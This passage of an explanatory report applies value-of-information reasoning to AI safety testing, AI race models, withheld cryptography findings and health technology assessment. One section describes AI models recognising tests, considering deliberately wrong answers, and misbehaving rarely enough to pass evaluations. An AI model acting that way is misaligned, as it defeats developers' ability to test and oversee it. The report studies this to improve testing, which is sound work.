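| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 0.03% | 1.4 steps |

The average delay in the fourth row is shorter than in the second only because it excludes the 41% of cases where nobody detects the crossing. In the last row, the developer has put most of its effort into severe dangers. It almost always detects the crossing eventually, but about one step later than with good tests at every level.

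By this formula, the chance of missing the crossing depends only on the total detection rate above the threshold. Moving tests down to just above the threshold therefore shortens the delay without making a miss more likely. But Bova and colleagues warn against testing only around the threshold, because the developer then can't see danger approaching and may be unprepared for it. Harm might also begin below a badly chosen threshold. If testers cover only the levels close to today's models, their estimates fall further and further behind the true danger. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between the threshold and the levels close to today's models. They also argue that a developer who starts late has to spend more in less time for even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

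The model measures delays, but to put a value on them, an analyst also needs the cost of each step in which a dangerous AI model goes undetected. If that cost is 100 and detection always leads to action, doubling the detection rate from 0.5 to 1 at every level saves an expected 84 over the five steps after the crossing. Doubling it again to 2 saves another 49. Improving the tests is worthwhile until the next improvement costs more than it saves.

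The single scale is a serious limitation, because the model can divide effort between mild and severe dangers but not between biology and cybersecurity. The detection rates are also not based on real data. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by two testing organizations, Apollo Research and METR, and found it difficult to infer detection rates from them. Their recommendation to balance the budget is therefore more useful than any particular split.

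### How much adaptive testing has saved

Within a single evaluation, testers can save effort by using early results to decide what to test next and when to stop. Researchers have measured large savings from this, but mostly when the goal was something other than making a better decision.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that stops an evaluation once the score is precise enough. In the study, this meant that the 97% interval was less than five percentage points wide or had almost stopped narrowing. The software would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in nine settings, and the scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those runs had 200 questions with ten attempts at each, so evaluations with fewer planned trials would save less.

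A decision doesn't always require a precise score. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can complete more than 20% of a set of tasks. If the model succeeds in 45 of its first 50 attempts, the developer can stop testing, but narrowing the uncertainty interval around the success rate to five points would take about 680 independent attempts. If the true rate were 21%, a five-point interval would still include the threshold. Even then, more testing might not be worthwhile, because adding safeguards and not adding them have almost the same payoff close to the threshold.

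Pilditch's software does account for one kind of serious mistake. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testers don't stop before seeing a rare success. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, but Pilditch tested this feature separately.

Other methods choose which questions to ask. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used a technique from educational testing that picks each question based on the model's answers so far. On AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark with 5,694 questions, six questions per model were enough to rank the models in nearly the same order as the full set. The method needed at least 80% fewer questions than the full set on every benchmark where it reached that standard. But on HarmBench, random questions worked just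 as well. On SafetyBench, about 556 random questions were enough, while the adaptive method had not reached the standard after 3,000.

A ranking shows which models are safer than others, but not whether any of them is safe enough to release. Questions that every current model handles safely help least with ranking, and Spagliardi and colleagues removed questions on which models hardly differed when they built fixed sets for reuse. A developer deciding whether to release a new model might want to keep some of these questions, because it would want to know if the model unexpectedly failed one.

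Savings are also smallest where models are hardest to tell apart. Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on shortening AI benchmarks in *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) and found that two close models may need almost the full set of questions. They found no proportion of questions that testers can safely drop from every benchmark. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) stops testing once the order of the models is known with enough confidence. It uses 32% fewer questions than adaptive tests of a fixed length and costs 39% less, partly because it tests the cheaper of two models when either would help to separate them. Adaptive tests can also take longer, because testers have to wait for one answer before choosing the next question.

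Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, come closer to a decision by weighting failures by their consequences. They used 824 recorded trials of an AI agent handling 70 airline customer-service scenarios. A failure counted for 1 point if the agent only had to look something up and 5 if it had to do something irreversible. Before each trial, their method draws a plausible failure rate for every scenario from what is known so far, multiplies it by the points for a failure there, and runs the scenario with the highest result. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the points that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% for testing every scenario equally. A simpler rule found 82% by mostly picking the scenario with the highest observed failure rate times points.

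This measure counts a failure each time it recurs. If an agent has mishandled the same refund five times, a sixth failure scores as much as the first, although the developer already knows it needs to fix the problem. A VOI calculation would assign almost no value to the sixth trial and more to testing a scenario where the developer is still unsure what to do.

The best way to choose tests also depends on what they are for. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared selection methods on ten benchmarks and found that different kinds of method work best for estimating an agent's success rate and for finding its failures early. It also cautions that the number of tasks is a poor guide to cost, since some tasks are much more expensive to run than others. A developer that wants both an accurate score and a list of faults may therefore have to divide its budget between two sets of tests. Maji and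 Ghose Chowdhury also warn that if the adaptive method has run few trials of a scenario and found no failures, the scenario has not been examined closely and may still be unsafe.

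## When information raises the risk: AI races and withheld findings

The guarantee that free information can't be expected to hurt applies only to a lone decision-maker. When other people also react to a finding, everyone can end up worse off.

### A forecast that ruins an insurance deal

In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can make everyone worse off by destroying their chance to insure one another. Suppose two farmers have planted their crops, one on high ground and one on low ground. In a wet year the high farm earns $100,000 and the low farm $36,000, and in a dry year the reverse is true. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree to pool their income, each gets $68,000 whatever the weather.

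Now suppose a perfect public forecast arrives before they sign. The farmer who is about to have a good year no longer wants to share, so each farmer has even odds of $100,000 or $36,000. If a farmer's utility is the square root of income, that gamble is worth the same as a certain $64,000. The forecast was free, but it came too late to change what anyone planted, and it leaves each farmer the equivalent of $4,000 worse off.

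The theorem doesn't apply here because the forecast removes the option of pooling, which needs the other farmer's consent. If the farmers had signed a pooling agreement before the forecast, the forecast would have done no harm.

Each farmer still has a reason to look at the forecast, because a farmer who saw it in secret could choose to sign only when a bad harvest was coming. If the neighbor suspected nothing, this would be worth the equivalent of about $15,000 to the first farmer and would cost the neighbor about $17,000.

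AI companies could face the same problem. Before they know who is ahead, they might all agree to slow down or share the benefits of success. A company that learns it has a big lead has less reason to agree.

### A race in which the winner's caution sets the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score wins, where

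score = capability − safety level

The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own.

The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium under each of three information conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The figures below are for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, which means that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

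- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Here it is exactly 1, so there is no risk of disaster.
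- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** The equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, which here is x/2. Weak teams gamble because they will probably lose anyway, and strong teams are careful. The strongest team wins, and the average risk is 33%.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead, because a rival with no precautions could overtake a more careful leader. The average risk is 42%.

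Each team wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.50 without information, 0.33 if each team knows only its own capability, and 0.29 if all capabilities are public. Making them public therefore has a value of −0.21 to each team, about a fifth of the value of a successful project.

The teams would find it hard to stay ignorant, for the same reason as the farmers. If one team secretly learned its own capability while the other kept taking full precautions, the first would gain about 0.02 and the other would lose about 0.06. If both teams learned their own capability, each would lose 0.17.

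### When knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

Knowing a rival's capability raises the risk most in a close race. Suppose the two capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.95, and the risk is 5%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows it leads by only 0.1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk is 90%. When the teams are far apart, the same knowledge lowers the risk. With capabilities of 1 and 0, the stronger team takes a 50% risk if it doesn't know how weak its rival is, and no risk if it does.

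Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found the same two opposing effects in a related model, where a lead can improve a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Public information encourages teams to race harder when they are close, but discourages them from racing when they are far apart. Whether it raises or lowers overall risk depends partly on how decisive a small lead is.

The balance also shifts within the original model. The table applies its formulas to two teams and shows the probability of disaster.

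| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Ignorance is always safest, but public information is better than private information when enmity is low and capability matters less. In the last row, the teams hardly mind losing to a careful rival. If they know only their own capabilities, a strong team can't take full precautions without letting weaker and more reckless teams win. If capabilities are public, a small lead is enough for the leader to take full precautions.

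Adding teams can have a much larger effect than these differences. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is 60% when no team has any information and 67% in the other two conditions.

### The case for openness

The safest condition in the model is probably no longer available. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies now publish benchmark scores when they release models, so they have a fair idea of how they compare, and the practical choice is how much more they should reveal.

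An enmity of 1 is also extreme, since most people would rather see a competitor succeed than have a disaster, even if they would hate to lose. The race model simplifies in other ways, assuming one race, one prize, and teams that already know exactly how much risk they add by cutting precautions. It doesn't cover the value of learning from an evaluation that an AI system is more dangerous than its developer thought, which might make every team more careful.

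The most important omission may be agreements between teams. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and that teams could escape the equilibrium by coordinating. In the case with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, suppose that public information gives the teams a chance to make an enforceable agreement to take full precautions. A 20% chance would lower the risk under openness from 42% to 33%, which is the risk under private information, so any higher chance would make openness safer. Openness would also be safer if it built enough trust to halve the enmity, since the risk would fall to 23%.

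An agreement to limit AI would also need a way to check compliance. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2026), a forum post, lists this as a reason to measure capabilities, along with better forecasts, knowing when to sound the alarm and knowing which defenses to build. The race model includes none of these benefits. It gives a reason to be careful about publishing who is ahead, but it is a weak argument against telling a regulator or warning people about a danger.

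The farmers' example suggests that companies could get some of both by agreeing on precautions before they compare capabilities, and then using the comparison to check compliance.

### Weaknesses that AI found in cryptography

Some findings are dangerous because of what people can do with them, whoever is ahead in the race. In 2011, Nick Bostrom called such dangers information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Detailed information, such as the design of a weapon, can be hazardous, but so can a general idea or drawing attention to something that people already know.

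AI companies faced such a hazard in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

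Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The NSA added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Waiting is therefore risky even if nobody can break the encryption yet, because better encryption next year won't protect a message that someone copied today.

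Accounts differ on what else the government asked for. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A second article by Faisal (2026), *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, cites a Reuters report that Google had paused too. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users could do and a first look at important findings. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether all the companies had paused, and the joint statement announced no pause. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the agency was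 disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

VandeHei says one reason officials might want a pause is fear that China could steal the work. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure and coordination with the government but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

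Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Castro (2026) also argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts thought such controls would hurt national security.

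Nearly everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies would prefer no new rules. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so seeing new weaknesses first could help it do both.

### Valuing research that might leak

The two sides can be compared with a simple formula:

value of the research = expected defensive gain − chance of a leak × harm from the leak

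The defensive gain from research and the expected harm from a leak both depend on whether an adversary would have found the weakness anyway. Suppose a company's research finds a weakness. In this invented example, an adversary who exploits it does 100 units of damage if defenders have had no warning and 40 if they have. If r is the chance that the adversary would find the weakness independently, the expected defensive gain is 60r. A leak does extra harm only if the adversary would not have found the weakness, so with a 20% chance of a leak the expected harm is (1 − r) × 0.2 × 40.

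| Chance that the adversary finds it anyway | Defensive gain | Expected harm from a leak | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 7.6 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 6 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| 30% | 18 | 5.6 | 12.4 |
| 60% | 36 | 3.2 | 32.8 |

The research is worth doing if r is above about 12%. Goldwasser in effect argues that r is high, while officials who fear theft worry about the chance of a leak. The companies' experience partly supports Goldwasser, since two of them separately found weaknesses within months. But both had some of the best AI models in the world, and an adversary with weaker ones might take longer.

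A small, closely guarded team is a compromise between open research and a pause. If it halves the chance of a leak, then at an r of 10% the research is worth 2.4 instead of −1.2, which makes the small team better than either alternative. But if the team also finds only half as many weaknesses, then at an r of 30% its work is worth 7.6, compared with 12.4 for open research. Restrictions make most sense for findings that an adversary would be unlikely to make on its own.

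The defensive gain also depends on people acting on the warning. If nobody replaced the weak encryption, the adversary would do 100 units of damage either way, so the gain would be zero and, at an r of 30%, the research would have a value of −14. The findings have already changed some decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own systems several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Other organizations may be slower. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

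The same reasoning explains why companies publish some weaknesses and withhold others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that affected no system in use. A leak of such findings does little harm, and publication lets other researchers check them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world is still choosing new encryption and can avoid the designs that fail.

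Withholding the details doesn't remove the hazard entirely. The December announcements revealed to everyone, including adversaries, that AI can find weaknesses in encryption still in use. But the government could hardly have persuaded thousands of organizations to replace their encryption quickly without giving a reason.

### Do benchmarks speed up dangerous AI?

Even a test that reveals no dangerous secret might do harm by helping developers build more powerful AI. In the comments on Charlie_Guthmann's post, MichaelDickens considers this by far the biggest disadvantage of benchmarks, because they attract investment by making progress more visible and help companies learn what works. MichaelDickens also doubts that the benefits are real, because people with power ignore alarming results. Another commenter, NickLaing, thinks benchmarks probably do more harm than good, since only an obvious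 leap in AI's abilities or a public disaster would alarm people.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht adds that developers can benefit from frightening results, because a model that could help with a cyberattack is evidently capable. Leicht also worries that if a company publishes a worrying result, releases the model anyway, and no disaster follows, people will learn to ignore such results and critics can use the episode to dismiss the next warning. Leicht proposes that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release.

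These writers argue from experience and incentives, and none of them measures how much benchmarks speed up AI development. Companies would track their own progress even without outside benchmarks, so those benchmarks cause only part of any speedup. Results also sometimes change decisions. For example, Anthropic decided from its test results that it could release Claude Sonnet 4 without the stricter safeguards it gave Opus 4.

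The objection is stronger for public benchmarks than for private evaluations. The developer in the release example gains 13.2 units from the 80% test whether or not it publishes the score. If publication would help rivals or attract investment to a dangerous race, the developer could show the result only to a regulator, though the public would then have to trust both the developer and the regulator.

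### When the model reacts to the test

An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. The concern applies to any model that behaves as if it were reasoning about the test, whether or not it is conscious or has real desires. In one early case, Claude 3.7 recognized that it was being tested and considered giving wrong answers to avoid looking too capable, but then submitted the correct ones.

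In one example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The company initially estimates a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant did this in a random 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. Passing all 1,000 would therefore lower the estimated chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

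But if a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, it will pass all 1,000 tests. A perfect record is then no evidence, so the chance stays at 50%.

If the assistant can't tell tests from real use, it risks being caught whenever it misbehaves. It would get the most insecure code into real use by misbehaving in about one task in 1,000. It would then have a 37% chance of passing the tests, so a perfect record lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 27%. This is much weaker evidence than the simple calculation suggested, but it still has some value. Testers can therefore gain a lot by making tests look like real use.

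A test that a model can recognize is worse than no test if the developer trusts it. Suppose that every dangerous model in the release example passes the test, but the developer still believes the test catches 80% of them. The developer releases all the dangerous models without safeguards, and its expected payoff falls from 50 without the test to −13.6 with it, so the test's value is −63.6. A developer who knew the truth would ignore the result and keep the safeguards, so the test would be worth zero. If only some dangerous models can recognize and pass the test, it is worth zero to a developer who knows their share when that share is above about 17%.

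### When advice discourages further checking

Correct advice from an AI system can lead people to make worse decisions even if they interpret it correctly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a model of a doctor who can pay for further tests before deciding whether to treat a patient.

| Patient's condition | Probability | Benefit of treatment |
|---|---|---|
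| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests. The resulting decisions have an average benefit of 0.364, or 0.120 after subtracting 0.244 for the doctor's time and effort on the tests. Now suppose an AI system identifies severe cases perfectly. The doctor treats those patients, for an average benefit of 0.300. Testing the other patients could at most find the mild cases, which isn't worth the effort, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them.

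The doctor is better off, because 0.300 without any effort is more than 0.120, but the benefit to patients has fallen by 17.6%. The theorem still holds for the doctor's payoff, but it doesn't apply to the patients, who don't put in the effort of testing. With other ways of measuring that effort, Chen and colleagues found that even the doctor can end up worse off.

They also proved that, under their assumptions about the cost of checking, advice can't make decisions worse when there are only two possible states. A developer that asks only whether a model is safe or dangerous would therefore avoid this problem. But a model can be dangerous in several ways, and an AI reviewer that reliably rules out the worst of them might lead people to stop looking for the others.

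More informative advice can make decisions worse before it makes them better, because it may be good enough to discourage people from making their own checks before it is good enough to replace those checks. This result comes from a mathematical model, and Chen and colleagues did not test it on doctors. They recommend that organizations using AI advice record how much people test, search and verify after receiving it, as well as what they decide.

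## Why decision-makers seldom use the method

Health economists have promoted VOI since the 1990s, but most economic studies of treatments still leave it out. *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) reviewed ten years of reports written for the health service in England and Wales. Of the 203 reports that combined a review of the evidence with an economic model, 25 used VOI. Only four of those calculated the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which an analyst needs to judge a particular study.

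The Dutch figures are even lower. *A review of health economic evaluation practice in the Netherlands* (Gabrio, 2023) compared studies published before and after 2016, when new national guidelines described VOI as a way to decide whether to collect more evidence. *Use of Value of Information in Healthcare Decision Making* (Bindels, Ramaekers and colleagues, 2015) looked at five assessments of expensive hospital drugs and found that none used VOI. The Netherlands paid for these drugs for four years while researchers gathered more data, and then reconsidered them, which is the kind of decision VOI is designed for.

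| Analyses examined | Used VOI |
|---|---|
| Reports with an economic model, England and Wales, 2004–2013 | 25 of 203 |
| Dutch studies based on a model, 2010–2015 | 1 of 10 |
| Dutch studies based on a model, 2016–2020 | 1 of 14 |
| Dutch assessments of expensive hospital drugs, 2013–2014 | 0 of 5 |

These counts don't show how many decisions changed because of the analyses. A later British review, *Use of Value of Information in the Context of the Cancer Drug Fund*, found that VOI was still "scarcely employed". The fund pays for promising cancer drugs while more evidence is collected, but it does not require a VOI analysis.

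### What happened when an English programme tried it

The best evidence about why people don't use VOI comes from a pilot in England. The Health Technology Assessment programme, which pays for research that the health service needs, asked economists at the University of York to test the method on its own choices. They built models for four topics in time for the programme's meetings in early 2003 (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004, *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*).

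One topic was whether children who keep getting urinary infections should take antibiotics long-term. In the model, long-term treatment was almost certainly better value than treating each infection as it came, so a trial comparing the two would have been worth very little. But it was unclear which antibiotic to use. For three-year-old girls without reflux (urine flowing back towards the kidneys), one drug had a 46% chance of being the best value and another had a 45% chance. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for these girls was £2.2 million over ten years, nearly half the total for all eight groups of children. For three-year-old boys with reflux, the EVPI was £23,000, far less than a trial would cost.

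The analysis therefore suggested a different question from the programme's original one. It also suggested following the children for longer than six months, because the largest uncertainty was how well the drugs work over time.

Two panels saw the models for the other topics, physiotherapy for lung disease and screening for an eye disease. Of the 21 members, 20 gave the introductory talk one of the top two scores, but nine found the model hard to understand. Nine said the model had contributed "not at all" to their decision, and only three gave its contribution one of the top two scores. But eight gave one of the top two scores for how helpful such models could be in the future.

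The screening panel did change a decision. Staff who advised the programme thought the analysis had contributed, but suggested that the panel might have changed its mind because it had re-examined the question carefully. Six of the panel's ten members said the model had contributed nothing, which fits the second explanation, though they may have underrated its influence.

The programme set the question and the study design, but Claxton and colleagues both built the models and judged whether the pilot had succeeded, so their conclusion that the method is feasible deserves some caution. The panels' scores are more convincing because they are less favourable. A second pilot, by Claxton, Eggington, Ginnelly and others (2005), looked at research recommendations made by NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to provide.

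### Barriers with some evidence behind them

**Time and skills.** Each model in the first pilot took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks. The programme's staff wrote summaries of 45 topics a year, so analyzing all of them would have taken 270 weeks of work a year, or about six full-time researchers. That is a small team for a national research programme, but Claxton and colleagues doubted that Britain had enough people with the right training, since NICE needed them too.

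The difficulty of the calculation is a less convincing reason for not using the method. All 24 model-based Dutch studies used repeated random simulation. Analysts can usually calculate EVPI from the same runs with little extra work, but 22 of the studies didn't report it. Slow computation does help explain why EVSI is so rare.

The English programme's topic summaries described a medical problem in general terms, without defining a clear decision. A VOI analyst needs to know which patients, treatments and alternatives the decision is about. The economists and the people writing the summaries worked separately and often ended up with different versions of the question.

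Grimm and Pouwels, in *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*, found something similar when they followed a Dutch decision about breast cancer screening. Some of the obstacles had little to do with VOI and would hinder any formal analysis. The people involved had trouble stating the aim of the assessment, building the economic model and dealing with uncertainty in general.

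**No agreed payoffs.** Bindels and colleagues held three discussion groups with 13 researchers, seven people from drug companies and five policy-makers. The researchers and company representatives said they needed an official price for a year of healthy life to interpret a VOI result, and the Netherlands had not set one. However, nobody has to agree on an exact price if further research looks worthwhile at every plausible price.

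Some environmental goals are harder to price. *A systematic map of methods for assessing societal benefits of Earth science information* argues that VOI models suit benefits such as higher profits or crop yields, but not the ways information can contribute to justice or a fair decision process. The whooping crane researchers didn't measure value in money, so they couldn't compare the value of a test with its cost.

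**Results that are hard to use.** The English panels' scores are evidence of this, and so is the Dutch groups' complaint that the best study on paper may be impossible in practice. For example, researchers can't run a randomized trial if every patient already takes the drug. This complaint is about how analysts choose which studies to compare, and they can avoid the problem by including only studies that someone could carry out.

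The discussion groups are weak evidence of how common these problems are. The organizers found participants through their own professional contacts and began each session with a talk on VOI. Only four of the 25 people had much experience with the method, and all four were researchers.

### Barriers that rest mostly on opinion

In many health systems, one body decides which treatments to pay for and another decides which research to fund. In England, NICE advised on treatments and the research programme commissioned studies. A body that approves drugs but cannot order trials may have little use for a calculation showing that a trial is worthwhile. In the Dutch groups, people from drug companies asked who should pay for the extra research. None of these studies measured how much this division reduces the use of VOI.

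Drug companies may also fear that a high EVPI will delay approval. The fear is reasonable, because the current Dutch guideline says that VOI helps to decide whether to postpone paying for a treatment. But a high EVPI can also support paying for the drug now while researchers collect more data. Whether a company gains or loses depends on which option the health service offers.

A more cynical explanation is that people avoid analyses that might give unwelcome answers. In their editorial *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) complain that funders mostly set priorities by consensus among experts and others with a stake in the outcome, which is hard to scrutinize and open to pressure from special interests. There is little direct evidence that people avoid VOI analysis for this reason. People from drug companies told Bindels and colleagues about one case in which decision-makers received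 a VOI analysis and ignored it. After the English pilot, the programme's advisers asked whether a result that contradicts people's prior beliefs is less plausible or shows why a model is needed.

If incentives affect what organizations publish, they should be more willing to publish analyses that support what they already want to do. The US Environmental Protection Agency's analysis of toxicity tests fits this pattern, since it favored a quick assessment that the agency's research office had proposed. But one example can't show that other agencies are suppressing analyses with less convenient results.

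### What has helped

Researchers have put most of their effort into making VOI easier to calculate. They developed the regression shortcuts in 2013 and 2014, and free web tools now do much of the calculation. The later British review still found only two studies that calculated EVSI.

Simplifying the model saves more time than speeding up the computing, because most of the work goes into building the model. One web tool needs only a few inputs, such as how uncertain a treatment's effect is, how common the outcome is without treatment and how many patients there are. But the US cancer network's quick estimates did not lead its committee to reverse any of its nine decisions.

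Training has been tested less. Many members of the English panels found the models difficult even after a briefing and a written introduction. Some thought the introduction was too technical, while others wanted more detail. Claxton and colleagues suggested letting panels ask for the model to be run again with different assumptions. This might build more trust than another briefing, since members could see whether their objections changed the results. Grimm and Pouwels proposed training, new tools and changes to how organizations work, but said researchers still had to test these in real assessments.

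The most forceful remedy is to make VOI compulsory. Describing it in the 2016 Dutch guidelines seems to have had little effect, although Gabrio's sample is too small to rule out a modest one. Over the same period, the share of model-based studies that included a tornado diagram, which charts how much each input changes the result, rose from three in ten to half. Analysts were therefore willing to report more about uncertainty, but they chose a method that doesn't show whether the decision would change.

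In 2024 the Dutch went further. Under the new guideline from Zorginstituut Nederland (2024), the national health care institute, anyone submitting an economic model should do the following:

1. Calculate EVPI for the whole decision.
2. Calculate the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for groups of inputs that a single study could measure.
3. Multiply both by the number of patients who would benefit, over at least five years.

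If the total is less than a study would cost, more research is probably not the best option, and the institute can decide on the evidence it has. If the total is large, the analyst can then calculate EVSI and the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). This step is optional because it depends on whether a study is feasible. The guideline addresses several of the discussion groups' complaints by explaining what to calculate and when to stop.

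*A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, by Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, compares the Dutch rules with those in Australia, Canada, England and Wales, and Norway. As of October 2024, only the Netherlands required VOI. According to *The New Dutch Guideline for Economic Evaluations in Healthcare*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, the requirement is expected to make it easier to judge whether more data would be worthwhile.

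Assessors do want better analysis of uncertainty. *What Tips the Scale Toward Reimbursement*, by Palsma, van Bemmelen and colleagues, reviewed about 60 Dutch drug evaluations from January 2023 to June 2025. The assessors' most common criticism was that the results were too uncertain and the analysts had not explored this properly. But requiring companies to calculate a VOI figure such as EVPI doesn't ensure that a committee will use it.

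### Whether low use means low worth

Perhaps decision-makers ignore VOI because it isn't worth the trouble. Some people in the Dutch groups doubted that it adds much to ordinary sensitivity analysis. Advisers to the English programme wondered whether the money would be better spent on fuller summaries of more topics.

Decision-makers also have reasons to distrust the figures. *Health Technology Decision-Making in an Imperfect World*, by Heath, Brennan and Grimm, points out that VOI analyses usually assume everyone will adopt whatever treatment turns out to be best, and calls this assumption unrealistic. As with the climate satellite, a study is worth less if people may not act on its results. A funder might then do better to spend the money persuading doctors to act on what they already know.

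The critics' best argument applies VOI's own logic to VOI analysis. Information that cannot change a decision is worth nothing, so even a good analysis wastes money if the committee will fund the same trials whatever the analyst reports.

A VOI analysis can pay for itself without changing many decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each analysis costs £20,000 and a better decision is worth £500,000. The analysis breaks even if it improves one decision in 25. If it improved one in ten, it would be worth two and a half times its cost, but there would still be a 39% chance of seeing no change in nine decisions. The cancer committee's record is therefore only weak evidence that the estimates were worthless, though it is no evidence that they were worthwhile. Even when an analysis does change a decision, the change is a benefit only if the new decision is better.

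Claxton and colleagues add that a committee can't avoid the difficult judgments by refusing to model them. It still has to decide what the question is, which evidence to trust and how much a mistake would matter. Without a model, it makes those judgments in private, and nobody can check how they led to the decision.

This is a good reason to be explicit, but not necessarily to calculate EVPI every time. If the English panel changed its decision because it had examined the question more closely, a funder might get some of the same benefit by asking each applicant which decision the study would inform and what result would change it. The funder could then reserve the full calculation for expensive studies where the answer isn't obvious. The Dutch groups also agreed that VOI isn't always necessary, for instance when a drug is clearly very good or very poor value.

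### Which barriers apply to AI

AI companies have made decisions suited to VOI analysis without publishing one. Anthropic and OpenAI published none when they added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. The SaferAI team's models of cyberattacks estimate harm but don't compare a developer's options. PilotGate, the software for choosing company AI pilots, calculates EVPI and EVSI, but its published examples are invented.

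A developer has some advantages over a health service. It usually pays for its own tests and decides whether to release the model, so it avoids the split between funding research and acting on it. The decision can be specific, such as whether to add a particular set of safeguards. A basic calculation for two options and a pass-or-fail test needs only seven numbers: four payoffs, the chance that the model is dangerous and the test's two error rates.

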